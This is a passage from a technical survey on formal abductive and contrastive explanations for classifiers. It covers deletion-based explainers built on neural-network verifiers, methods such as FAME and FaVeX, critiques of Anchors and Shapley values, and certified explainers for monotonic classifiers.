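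The fixed features have the opposite problem, because they must keep their exact values. An AXp for the small network guarantees class A when x2 is exactly 0, a value that may never occur again. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces exact values with sets of values. The explanation for the small network would become "x2 is below 1", which guarantees class A for every x1. A form of the hitting-set duality still holds for inflated explanations.

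### There can be many correct explanations

The majority model has about 2 × 10^29 AXps, all equally correct. Even in the loan example, the bank could present either {1, 2} or {1, 3} and might choose whichever sounds better.

Researchers have worried that different explainers disagree about the same prediction. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey treats this variety as harmless, because the explanations may simply be different abductive explanations. This defence applies only if each explanation is sufficient for the prediction, which heuristic explainers do not guarantee.

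The list of CXps is sometimes much shorter than the list of AXps. Suppose a model has ten pairs of features and returns 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. If all 20 features are 1, there are 1,024 AXps, one for each way of choosing a feature from every pair. The only CXps are the ten pairs themselves, and they describe the same behaviour completely. For the majority model, neither list is short, so an explainer can show only a sample or a summary.

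### A sufficient set of features is not a cause

The applicant's guarantor belongs to the AXp {1, 2}, but the loan would have been approved without one because the collateral would have secured it. A feature can therefore help guarantee a result without being a cause in the everyday sense that the result would have been different without it. CXps are closer to that sense. The CXp {1} shows that approval depended on the income, and the CXp {2, 3} shows that it depended on having either the guarantor or the collateral.

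Even a CXp describes only the model. It keeps all the other features fixed, but an applicant's features often change together. For example, someone who sells a house to pay off debts may no longer have collateral. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that Miller's account of contrastive explanation extends Halpern and Pearl's structural causal models, which specify how some variables determine others, information that a CXp lacks.

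A defender of the formal definitions can reply that they describe only the model's behavior. A program can set each input independently, so the statement "change these features in this way and the class changes" is true of the model. Finding out whether a person could bring about that change would also require a causal model of the person's circumstances.

AXps and CXps depend only on which class a network assigns to each input, so they also don't describe how the network computes its answer. A tool such as ReluSplitter can rewrite a network's neurons without changing any AXp or CXp, provided the network is evaluated in exact real arithmetic.

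## Computing explanations by questioning a verifier

A verifier can check whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the class, but an explainer has to find a minimal set with this guarantee. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so there are 2^784 possible sets. The standard method finds a minimal set with 784 queries to the verifier.

### The deletion algorithm

The explainer starts with every feature fixed at its original value, which trivially guarantees the class. It then goes through the features one at a time:

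1. Free the feature, so that it can move within distance ε along with all the features freed earlier.
2. Ask the verifier whether the class can now change.
3. If the answer is "proved", leave the feature free. If it is "refuted", fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

The features that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation (AXp).

On the small network m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) at (0, 0) with radius 1.2, the explainer first frees x1. No counterexample exists while x2 is fixed, so the verifier returns "proved" and x1 stays free. Freeing x2 as well allows the counterexample (0, 1.2), so the explainer fixes x2 again and returns {x2}, the only AXp at this radius.

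Huang and Marques-Silva show that the explainer can find a minimal set with one query per feature. Their argument uses monotonicity, which means that freeing more features only adds inputs to the region, so any counterexample already there remains. For example, if freeing a certain pixel allows a counterexample when 100 other pixels are free, the same counterexample is still available after the explainer frees 200 more.

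Even so, 784 queries at 60 seconds each take about 13 hours for one image. The explainer can't run them all at once, because each query depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

A similar algorithm that works in the opposite direction finds a contrastive explanation (CXp). It starts with every feature free and a known counterexample, then fixes one feature at a time. The explainer keeps a feature fixed if the class can still change, and frees it again otherwise. On the small network, the class can still change with x1 fixed, but not with both x1 and x2 fixed, so the CXp is also {x2}.

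### How a verifier's errors pass into an explanation

Suppose the verifier uses only interval bounds. When the explainer frees x1, both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 1.2, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Because this bound is negative, the verifier cannot prove that the margin stays positive, and an attack finds no counterexample because none exists. The explainer has to keep x1 to be safe, so it returns {x1, x2}.

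The triangle relaxation does better on the same query. The second ReLU's output is at most (x1 + 1.2)/2, which gives

m ≥ 1 + 2·max(0, x1) − (x1 + 1.2)/2.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.4, at x1 = 0. The verifier outputs "proved", and the explainer returns the true AXp, {x2}.

The explanation {x1, x2} is too large, but fixing both features guarantees the class. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that if the explainer treats every timeout as a counterexample, the final set is still sufficient, though it may contain superfluous features.

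A false "proved" does more damage. The earlier verifier with a mistyped triangle formula gave a lower bound of 0.4 at radius 1.2, even with both features free. An explainer that relied on it would free both features and return the empty set, meaning that no change within the radius can alter the class, which the input (0, 1.2) disproves. An explainer that treats a failed attack as a proof can make the same mistake, since PGD finds no counterexample from half of all starting points on this network.

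| Verifier's error | Effect on an AXp | Effect on a CXp |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Still sufficient, but may be too large | Can still change the class, but may be too large |
| False "refuted" | Still sufficient, but may be too large | May be unable to change the class |
| False "proved" | May be insufficient | Can still change the class, but may be too large |

A false "refuted" is easy to catch if the verifier supplies its counterexample, because the explainer can run the model on it.

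Finding an AXp may take hundreds of "proved" answers, but its sufficiency depends only on the last one. That answer covers all the features left free at the end, so its region includes the regions of all the earlier proofs. If it is correct, errors in the earlier proofs don't affect sufficiency. Minimality depends on the counterexamples, one for each feature in the explanation.

If the verifier wrongly answers "proved" to one query and answers every later query correctly, it will refute all the later ones, because the counterexample it missed lies in each of their regions. The explainer then keeps every remaining feature, so the explanation may be very large but still insufficient.

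### Which explanation the algorithm finds

A model can have many AXps, and the order in which the explainer frees the features determines which one it finds. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have either a steady income or both a guarantor and collateral. An applicant with all three has two AXps: income alone, and guarantor plus collateral. If the explainer frees income first, the other two features still ensure approval, so it finds the pair. If it frees income last, it finds the shorter explanation, income alone.

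Freeing the least important features first therefore helps. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, since the explanation is supposed to reveal which features are important. In practice, explainers use estimates of importance that take little computation. For each feature, FaVeX, an explainer by De Palma and colleagues, computes a lower bound on the margin with only that feature free. It then frees the features with the highest bounds first. On the small network, the triangle relaxation gives 0.4 for x1 and −0.2 for x2, so x1 correctly comes first. Interval bounds give −0.2 for both and can't rank them.

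VeriX+, an earlier explainer, also ranks features by a bound, but it bounds the logit of the predicted class and ignores the competing classes. De Palma and colleagues compared the feature orders on a network with 20 ReLUs trained on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with the order from VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, 357 with VeriX+'s order and 352 with FaVeX's. On a handwritten-digit network with 100 ReLUs, VeriX+'s order gave the smallest explanations, at 77 pixels, compared with 83 and 102 for two versions of FaVeX's order.

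An explainer can also list every AXp and CXp by adapting MARCO, an algorithm that finds all the minimal conflicts in a set of constraints. A SAT solver proposes a set of features to fix. If the set guarantees the class, the explainer shrinks it to an AXp, and otherwise it extracts a CXp from the free features. Each result rules out further proposals. For the applicant with all three features in the original loan model, x1 and (x2 or x3), the exchange could go like this:

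| Proposed fixed set | Result | Rule for later proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | CXp {1} | Fix 1 |
| {1} | CXp {2, 3} | Fix 2 or 3 |
| {1, 2} | AXp {1, 2} | Don't fix both 1 and 2 |
| {1, 3} | AXp {1, 3} | Don't fix both 1 and 3 |

No set satisfies all four rules, so the list is complete. Listing every explanation is practical only if the model has few of them, because each needs its own queries.

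### From 20 ReLUs to batches of pixels

The first formal explainers for neural networks, from 2019, let the free features take any value. Huang and Marques-Silva report that these explainers could handle only about 20 ReLUs. They instead limited how far the features could move from their original values, which let them use the verifier Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. These networks each have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, so an explanation takes five queries. Each query had a time limit of 80 minutes, and explanations took longer with a distance limit of 0.1 than with 0.05.

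Images need far more queries. VeriX, which Wu and colleagues introduced for images in 2023, uses the deletion algorithm with a verifier and a chosen order of pixels. According to De Palma and colleagues, VeriX and VeriX+ could produce provably minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks with many inputs, their explanations were sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

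Running queries in parallel saves some time, but the explainer can't use all the answers. In the loan example, freeing either the guarantor or the collateral alone doesn't change the decision, but freeing both can. An explainer that tests several features individually in parallel can therefore accept only one of the "proved" answers. It can accept every "refuted" answer, because those counterexamples remain valid when it frees more features.

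VeriX+, which followed in 2024, added a binary search. It first tries to free a whole batch of pixels with one query. If that fails, it splits the batch in half and tries each half. If only one of 784 pixels is necessary, this takes about 20 queries. But if every pixel is necessary, the search fails at every level and needs 1,567 queries, twice as many as the deletion algorithm. QuickXplain, which also splits the features in half, has the same weakness. Huang and Marques-Silva didn't use it on ACAS Xu because they expected it to need more than five queries there.

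### Freeing many features from one calculation

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, can free several features with each query. A verifier such as CROWN computes a linear lower bound on the margin, which shows how much each feature could lower the bound. The explainer can free any batch of features whose combined reductions leave the bound positive. This is sound because the bound accounts for all of them changing together.

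If the region is too large, the bound is already negative before any feature moves. On the small network at radius 1.2, CROWN with slope 0.25 gives

m ≥ −0.2 − 0.5·x2,

and no feature can be freed. FAME therefore begins with a smaller region in which only a limited number of features can differ from their original values. If at most one can, x1 + x2 lies between −1.2 and 1.2 instead of −2.4 and 2.4, and the bound becomes

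m ≥ 0.4 − 0.5·x2.

Changing x1 doesn't lower this bound at all, while changing x2 can lower it by 0.6. FAME can therefore free x1 but not x2.

With several classes, the batch must satisfy one such condition for each competing class. Finding the largest batch is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so FAME picks features greedily. It then recalculates the bounds and looks for another batch. After that, it tests the remaining features with CROWN. The result is minimal only relative to CROWN, since a stronger verifier might free more features. An optional last stage uses attacks to confirm which features are necessary and VeriX+ with Marabou to check the rest.

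Boumazouza and colleagues compared average explanation sizes and times on a laptop, with radius 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
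| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its explanations were smaller on three. A set that isn't minimal can be smaller than a minimal one because the two methods may be converging on different AXps. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the last stage took over two minutes and removed no pixels. More rounds of FAME don't always produce smaller explanations. On the fully connected GTSRB network, a single greedy round took about one second and produced explanations averaging 243 pixels, fewer than the full procedure's average.

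The method also produced explanations for a VNN-COMP residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, though they note that CROWN's bounds get looser as networks get deeper.

### Starting with a smaller network

Each query can also take less computation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly in the region. The merged network has fewer neurons and outputs a range for each logit that contains the original network's value. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the original network is robust too.

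If the ranges overlap, the explainer takes an input that could change the class in the merged network and runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the feature is necessary. Otherwise, the explainer splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Given enough time, this produces the same explanation as the deletion algorithm on the original network.

These tests used CORA as the verifier. Merging cut the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from about 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. The speedup matters most under a time limit, because every feature the explainer hasn't reached stays in the explanation. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation had 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

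The size of the explanations also depends on how much the network is merged. With the MNIST networks held at 10% of their neurons, the explanations still had 507 pixels at the time limit, compared with 286 at 50% and 373 at 90%. Small merged networks are quick to verify but too imprecise to show that many pixels can be left out, while large ones are precise but slow to verify.

### FaVeX and the three kinds of feature

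De Palma and colleagues found that the deletion algorithm breaks down on large networks. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, it found no counterexamples, even after several hours on one image.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that the margin at a 784-pixel image is 10, each free pixel can lower it by 0.15, and the verifier's bound is always 2 below the true minimum. With 53 pixels free, the true minimum is 2.05 and the bound is 0.05, so the verifier succeeds. With 54 free, the true minimum is 1.9 and the bound is -0.1, so the verifier fails even though no counterexample exists. The algorithm fixes the 54th pixel again and tries the next one, with the same result. All 731 remaining queries end in "unknown", however good the attack is.

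FaVeX avoids this by leaving unresolved features free in later queries. In the example, leaving the 13 unresolved pixels free brings the number of free pixels to 66 and lowers the true minimum to 0.1. Freeing any one of the remaining 718 pixels lowers it to −0.05, so an attack can now find a counterexample for each of them.

FaVeX sorts the features into three groups:

- **Invariant:** the verifier has proved that these features can all move together without changing the class.
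- **Counterfactual:** freeing this feature along with the invariant and unknown ones allows a counterexample, which the verifier has found.
- **Unknown:** the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

De Palma and colleagues call the counterfactual and unknown features together a verifier-optimal explanation. It is sufficient because the verifier has proved that the invariant features can move freely. If the verifier never returns "unknown", the explanation is an ordinary AXp. On the small network at radius 1.2, a verifier with interval bounds and a good attack would label x1 unknown and x2 counterfactual, which is more informative than the plain set {x1, x2}.

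A counterfactual label doesn't prove that a feature is necessary, though, because the counterexample may depend on the unknown features. In De Palma and colleagues' example of a network with nine medical inputs, the ordinary algorithm proves that x8 can be freed, but FaVeX labels x8 counterfactual because it has left the unknown feature x7 free.

### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries often differ by only one feature, so FaVeX reuses work from earlier ones. When branch and bound finishes a query, FaVeX saves the final cases and starts the next query from them. In the medical example, the verifier splits one query into three cases, and the next query begins with those three. This is sound because the saved cases still cover every combination of signs.

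FaVeX also reuses the results of attacks. It starts from the most promising input from the previous search and changes only the newly freed feature, trying 128 starting points at once. It uses binary search for batches of pixels, with a tenth of the usual time limit. After the first failure on a single pixel, it switches to testing one pixel at a time.

De Palma and colleagues tested these changes on small networks, using the same verifier and pixel order throughout. The times are averages over 100 images.

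| ReLUs | Data | Explanation size | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 71 pixels | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | GTSRB | 352 pixels | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | MNIST | 83 pixels | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | GTSRB | 287 pixels | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 204 pixels | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

On the CIFAR-10 network, reusing branches cut the binary search from 198 to 111 seconds. Adding the restricted attack reduced the time to 25 seconds, and switching to single pixels brought it down to 14.

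The larger tests used convolutional networks with roughly 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs. The ordinary algorithm found no counterexamples in any of these tests, so every pixel in its explanations is unresolved.

| ReLUs | Data and radius | Ordinary explanation | Counterfactual pixels | Unknown pixels | Time for verifier-optimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | MNIST, 0.25 | 248 pixels, 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
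| 24,600 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 pixels, 2.5 h | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 452 pixels, 4.0 h | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 pixels, 7.1 h | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

Most of the gain here comes from the new definition. Computing verifier-optimal explanations for the largest CIFAR-10 network took De Palma and colleagues 1.9 hours one pixel at a time and 1.8 hours with FaVeX. Reusing branches didn't help on the larger networks, probably because with so many ReLUs, a split that is useful for one query is seldom useful for the next.

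The results for the largest networks are averages over only three images, so small differences mean little. The explanations are also long, with 457 of the 784 pixels on MNIST, and are hard to interpret unless the counterfactual pixels form a recognisable shape. De Palma and colleagues show one digit where they do.

### Is explanation only as scalable as verification?

Marques-Silva argues that computing a distance-restricted explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features. For finding one AXp of a neural network, the claim holds in both directions. A verifier that decides every query quickly gives an AXp after one query per feature. Conversely, the AXp is the empty set exactly when the network is robust, so any program that finds AXps also decides robustness.

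The number of features can determine whether the deletion algorithm is practical. α,β-CROWN can verify some properties of VGG16, but the network has 150,528 input values, so the algorithm would take 42 hours to explain one prediction even at one second per query.

Explanation queries also tend to be harder than ordinary robustness queries. The algorithm frees features until hardly any margin is left, so many of its queries are borderline. In the simplified 784-pixel example with an exact verifier, the first query has a minimum margin of 9.85, but the last 718 all have a minimum of −0.05. The designer of a robustness benchmark can choose a radius that avoids such cases.

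Explaining is easier in another respect, because a sufficient explanation doesn't require an answer to every query. FAME gets useful results from CROWN alone, and a developer can stop the method of Bassan and colleagues early and still have a sufficient set. The user then has no assurance that every feature in the set is needed.

Some types of model avoid the problem because their queries are easy to answer. For a decision tree, the explainer frees a feature and looks for a path that agrees with the fixed features and ends in a different class. With 784 features and 1,000 leaves, this takes at most 784,000 simple checks. Queries are also easy to answer for monotone classifiers such as the loan model, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal. The explainer can set all the free features to 0 and run the model once. If that applicant gets the loan, so does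 every other applicant with the same fixed features.

Marques-Silva lists naive Bayes classifiers as another easy case. Random forests and boosted trees are hard to explain in theory, but SAT solvers and related tools can explain many of them efficiently. Medium-sized and large neural networks, however, have remained difficult since 2019.

Some neural networks also have a structure that makes them easier to explain. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. The features don't interact, so an explainer can work out how far each one could lower the margin, sort the features by that amount, and search for the point where no more can be freed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Each query concerns a small network with one input, but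 the method still needs a complete verifier and is subject to its time limits and numerical tolerances. An additive model also can't represent a rule in which two features matter only in combination.

Certified training, which aims for easily verified networks, can help without such a restriction. The earlier example of such a network, m′(x1, x2) = 1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), has the same AXp as m at radius 1.2. With x1 free and x2 fixed, interval bounds give m′ a minimum margin of 1, so even the crudest verifier is enough to find {x2}.

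De Palma and colleagues used convolutional networks that had all undergone certified training, at radius 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They computed explanations at larger radii, where the networks were harder to verify. Even with certified training, explaining one prediction of the largest networks took more than an hour, and they point out that these networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

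## Checking explainers

Heuristic explainers such as Anchors, LIME and SHAP do not prove their answers. A verifier can check some of these answers, such as a claim that certain features guarantee the prediction, by proving or refuting them. Formal explainers rely on proofs, but a bug in their code can still make their explanations wrong.

### Testing an Anchors rule

Anchors returns an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has a steady income, the model approves the loan". Its developers describe an anchor as a rule that makes the prediction hold locally, so that "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) takes this description literally. A rule that fits the description is a weak AXp, so a solver can test it by looking for an input that matches the rule but that the model classifies differently.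 If no such input exists, the rule is sufficient. Repeating the test with each of the rule's features left out in turn then shows whether any is superfluous.

The loan model requires a steady income and either a guarantor or collateral. For an applicant who has all three, the rule "steady income" is incorrect, a rule that lists all three features is redundant, and "steady income and a guarantor" is correct.

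Marques-Silva gives results for Anchors on boosted trees trained on five datasets:

| Dataset | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending (loans) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On four of the datasets, at least four out of five rules fail, but on Lending almost all are correct. So how far a user can trust Anchors depends heavily on the model and the data.

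Under this test, one exception makes a rule incorrect, even if the rule holds for 99.9% of the inputs that match it. Anchors searches for rules that hold on most of the inputs it samples, so the test judges it by its developers' wording rather than by what the algorithm is designed to do. In 2019, Narodytska and colleagues counted the exceptions instead of looking for just one. Marques-Silva describes the chance of a wrong prediction in their results as significant.

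The solver may also choose impossible inputs, as with AXps. Marques-Silva cites later work that ruled out such inputs using constraints inferred from the data, which made the results for heuristic explainers less negative on average.

LIME and SHAP return a score for each feature instead of a rule, so researchers have to turn the scores into a set of important features to test these tools in the same way. Marques-Silva reports similar results for both tools but gives no figures. These results are weaker evidence than the ones for Anchors, because neither tool is meant to produce a sufficient set.

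Even a rule read directly off a simple model can fail the test. A decision list applies its rules in order and uses the first one that matches. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, the second rule returns class 0 if x2, x4 and x6 are all 1. Those three values are not sufficient for class 0, because the first rule returns class 1 if x1 and x3 are both 1. For the input in the example, x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1 are sufficient without x2, because x3 = 0 prevents the first rule from matching and a later rule also returns class 0.

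Testing whether a rule is sufficient takes only one query, much less work than computing an AXp with the deletion algorithm. The verifier may still return "unknown" on a large network, which leaves the rule untested.

### Checking a rule against data

A developer could check the rule against a dataset instead of using the verifier. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) reports that testing sufficiency over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Over a sample of m inputs with n features, the test takes time proportional to m × n. With 10,000 applicants and 20 features, that is at most 200,000 comparisons for any model.

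But a rule can hold throughout the sample and fail elsewhere. Suppose the sample contains only two loan applicants, (1, 1, 1), whom the model approves, and (0, 0, 0), whom it refuses. In this sample, "steady income" is sufficient for approval and "no guarantor" is sufficient for refusal. An applicant with steady income and collateral but no guarantor matches both rules, so one of them must fail.

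Amgoud and colleagues prove that no explainer that works from a sample can always return an explanation made up of the input's own values, leave out every superfluous feature, and avoid such conflicts. Weak AXps over the whole input space never have these conflicts, because an input that matched two conflicting explanations would need to have two classes.

### How Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature first

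SHAP estimates game-theory scores called Shapley values. For a model that outputs 0 or 1, let φ(S) be the average output over all inputs that agree with the explained input v on the features in S. Suppose we fix the features at their values in v, one at a time and in random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in φ when that feature is fixed.

Critics compare these scores with relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one AXp or, equivalently, to at least one CXp. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The tree has four yes-or-no features and returns 1 only when x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. It could represent an alarm that sounds when exactly one of three sensors is triggered, unless the machine is in maintenance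 mode (x1 = 1).

The input is (0, 0, 0, 0), so the machine is running normally, no sensor is triggered and the alarm is silent. As long as all three sensors stay at 0, the alarm stays silent in either mode. Any sensor that is free to change can set off the alarm. The only AXp is therefore {2, 3, 4}, the CXps are {2}, {3} and {4}, and the maintenance mode is irrelevant.

The alarm sounds for three of the 16 possible inputs, so the average output starts at 3/16. The effect of fixing x1 = 0 depends on how many sensors are already fixed:

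| Sensors already fixed | Average before fixing x1 | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, these four cases are equally likely, so the Shapley value of x1 is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The same calculation gives about −0.120 for each sensor. So x1 has the largest score in absolute value, although it is the only feature that has no bearing on why the alarm is silent.

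Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at each of their 16 inputs. The table gives the share of functions that have each problem on at least one input, with scores compared by absolute value.

| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
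| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% |

The shares are much lower for individual inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at most 10% of the roughly one million inputs, and has the largest score on 0.16% of them.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for the same problem in two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) of a tree for medical diagnosis, and on 82 of 486 (16.8%) of a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. They also point out that if an adversarial example changes no more features than necessary, every feature it changes is relevant. Someone trying to set off the alarm would therefore gain nothing from changing the top-ranked feature, which is irrelevant.

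### What the scores do measure

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the scores have a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. For the alarm, this difference is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16, which is the sum of the four scores. Normal running makes an alarm more likely on average, so x1 has a positive score. The quiet sensors make an alarm less likely, so their scores are negative, and together they outweigh x1's.

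Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument from signs because x1 plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. They also show that signs do not reliably separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. In 11.65% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

Much of the dispute is about what "no influence" means. Advocates of Shapley values promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of zero. The mathematical rule behind that promise applies only to features that never change the average, whichever other features are fixed. The maintenance mode does change the average, so its non-zero score does not break the rule. The critics call a feature unimportant if no AXp contains it. Both definitions are consistent, but a user who wants to know which features to change needs the critics' definition. A ranking by Shapley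 value can mislead that user.

Some of the counterexamples with more than two classes are easier to answer. In one, Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with two yes-or-no features. It returns class 3 if x1 = 1, and otherwise class 4 if x2 = 1 and class 0 if x2 = 0. At (1, 1), only x1 matters for class 3, yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.5, because the calculation averages the class numbers. These averages are meaningless if the classes are only names. With an output of 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, the scores become 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, as they should be. The objection still holds for the alarm, whose output is already 0 or 1, and for models that predict a real quantity.

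A separate problem is that the SHAP tool only approximates Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang say their experiments suggest little or no correlation between its results and the exact values. If so, even users who want Shapley values may not get good estimates of them from the tool.

### Scores built from abductive explanations

Marques-Silva's 2024 survey lists several proposed replacements for these scores, most of them closely tied to AXps and CXps. One keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output φ(S) with 1 if fixing S guarantees the class and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, this gives each sensor 1/3 and the maintenance mode 0. For the loan applicant with all three features, income gets 2/3, and the guarantor and collateral get 1/6 each. An irrelevant feature always scores zero, because fixing it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

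A simpler option is to score each feature by the share of AXps that contain it. Income then scores 1, and the guarantor and collateral score 1/2 each.

Both kinds of score need far more computation than a single explanation. The second requires a list of all AXps, which can be enormous. The first can be estimated by fixing features in random orders and using the verifier to find the feature in each order that makes the fixed set sufficient. With 784 pixels, a binary search takes about ten queries per order. At a minute per query, a thousand orders would take about a week.

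### A certified explainer for monotonic classifiers

In the 2026 talk *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva argues that logic-based methods guarantee that the explanations they compute are rigorous. That guarantee applies to the definitions and algorithms, but a program that implements them can still contain mistakes.

Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, tackled this problem for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature rises. The algorithm keeps two copies of the input, a low one and a high one, and takes the features one at a time:

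1. Set the feature to its lowest value in the low copy and its highest value in the high copy.
2. Run the model on both copies.
3. If both have the original class, leave the feature free. Otherwise restore its original value in both copies and keep it in the explanation.

For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), suppose the algorithm starts by freeing the collateral. The low copy is then (1, 1, 0) and the high copy is (1, 1, 1). The model approves both, so the collateral stays free. Freeing the guarantor as well changes the low copy to (1, 0, 0), which the model refuses. Freeing the income instead changes it to (0, 1, 0), which the model also refuses. Both features therefore stay fixed, and the AXp is {1, 2}.

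For a monotonic classifier, two runs of the model per feature are enough, so no solver is necessary. Marques-Silva (2021) states in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* that the time needed is linear in the model's own running time.

Hurault and Marques-Silva proved the algorithms correct in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. They then extracted a program from the proofs instead of rewriting the code by hand, which could have introduced mistakes. They report that their experiments show the approach scales.

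The algorithm uses monotonicity only to conclude that every input between the two copies has the same class as they do. Hurault and Marques-Silva prove that it also works for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. The proof does not cover models that belong to neither family. On the alarm model at (0, 0, 0, 0), for example, the algorithm could free the maintenance mode first. The high copy would then have x1 = 1, which keeps the alarm silent whatever the sensors do. The algorithm would free all four features and return the empty set, although one triggered sensor is enough to set off the alarm.

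*Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends this line of work from computing one explanation to listing multiple explanations, again for monotonic classifiers.

### Bugs in formal explainers

Most formal explainers have no such proof. *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025) examined PyXAI, a public Python library that computes formal explanations for tree-based models, and found incorrect explanations on most of the datasets it used. So even though an AXp is precisely defined, a tool's output may not satisfy the definition.

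The test for Anchors rules also works on a formal explainer, preferably with an independently written solver. Hitting-set duality gives a check that takes even less computation and does not involve the model. Every AXp must share at least one feature with every CXp of the same prediction, so if a tool returns the AXp {2} and the CXp {1, 3}, at least one of them is wrong. AXps can also be compared across inputs. Without a distance limit, AXps for two inputs with different classes must contain a common feature with different values. Passing these checks does not prove that an explanation is correct.

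### What a certificate for an explanation would contain

To avoid having to trust the explainer, a user could ask for evidence with each explanation. The evidence depends on the statement:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing these features can change the class | One input |
| No smaller part of the set can do so (CXp) | In addition, one proof for each feature in the set |
| Fixing these features guarantees the class | One proof |
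| None of them is superfluous (AXp) | In addition, one counterexample for each feature in the set |

One run of the model is enough to check that the change in a CXp works, but proving that the CXp is minimal takes more work. For the loan CXp {2, 3}, the input (1, 0, 0) shows that the applicant would lose the loan with neither a guarantor nor collateral. Two proofs are then needed, one to show that losing only the guarantor would not change the decision and one to show the same for the collateral.

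An AXp's minimality is easier to check than its sufficiency. An explanation with 83 pixels needs one proof of sufficiency, for the last "proved" answer, and 83 counterexamples to show minimality, each checked with one run of the network.

The small network m(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) has the AXp {x2} at (0, 0) with radius 1.2. Write a1 and a2 for the two ReLU outputs. A complete certificate would contain:

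- **The question:** the network, the input, the radius, the predicted class A and the fixed set {x2}.
- **A proof of sufficiency:** Farkas multipliers that rule out a counterexample with x2 = 0. The constraints are −1 − 2a1 + a2 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ 0, a1 − x1 ≥ 0 and (x1 + 1.2)/2 − a2 ≥ 0. With multipliers 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, they add up to −0.4 ≥ 0, which is false.
- **A counterexample for x2:** the input (0, 1.2), where the margin is −0.2.

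The checker would add up the constraints, run the network at (0, 1.2), and confirm that this input lies within the radius. For a larger explanation, the checker would also have to confirm that each counterexample changes only the free features and the feature in question.

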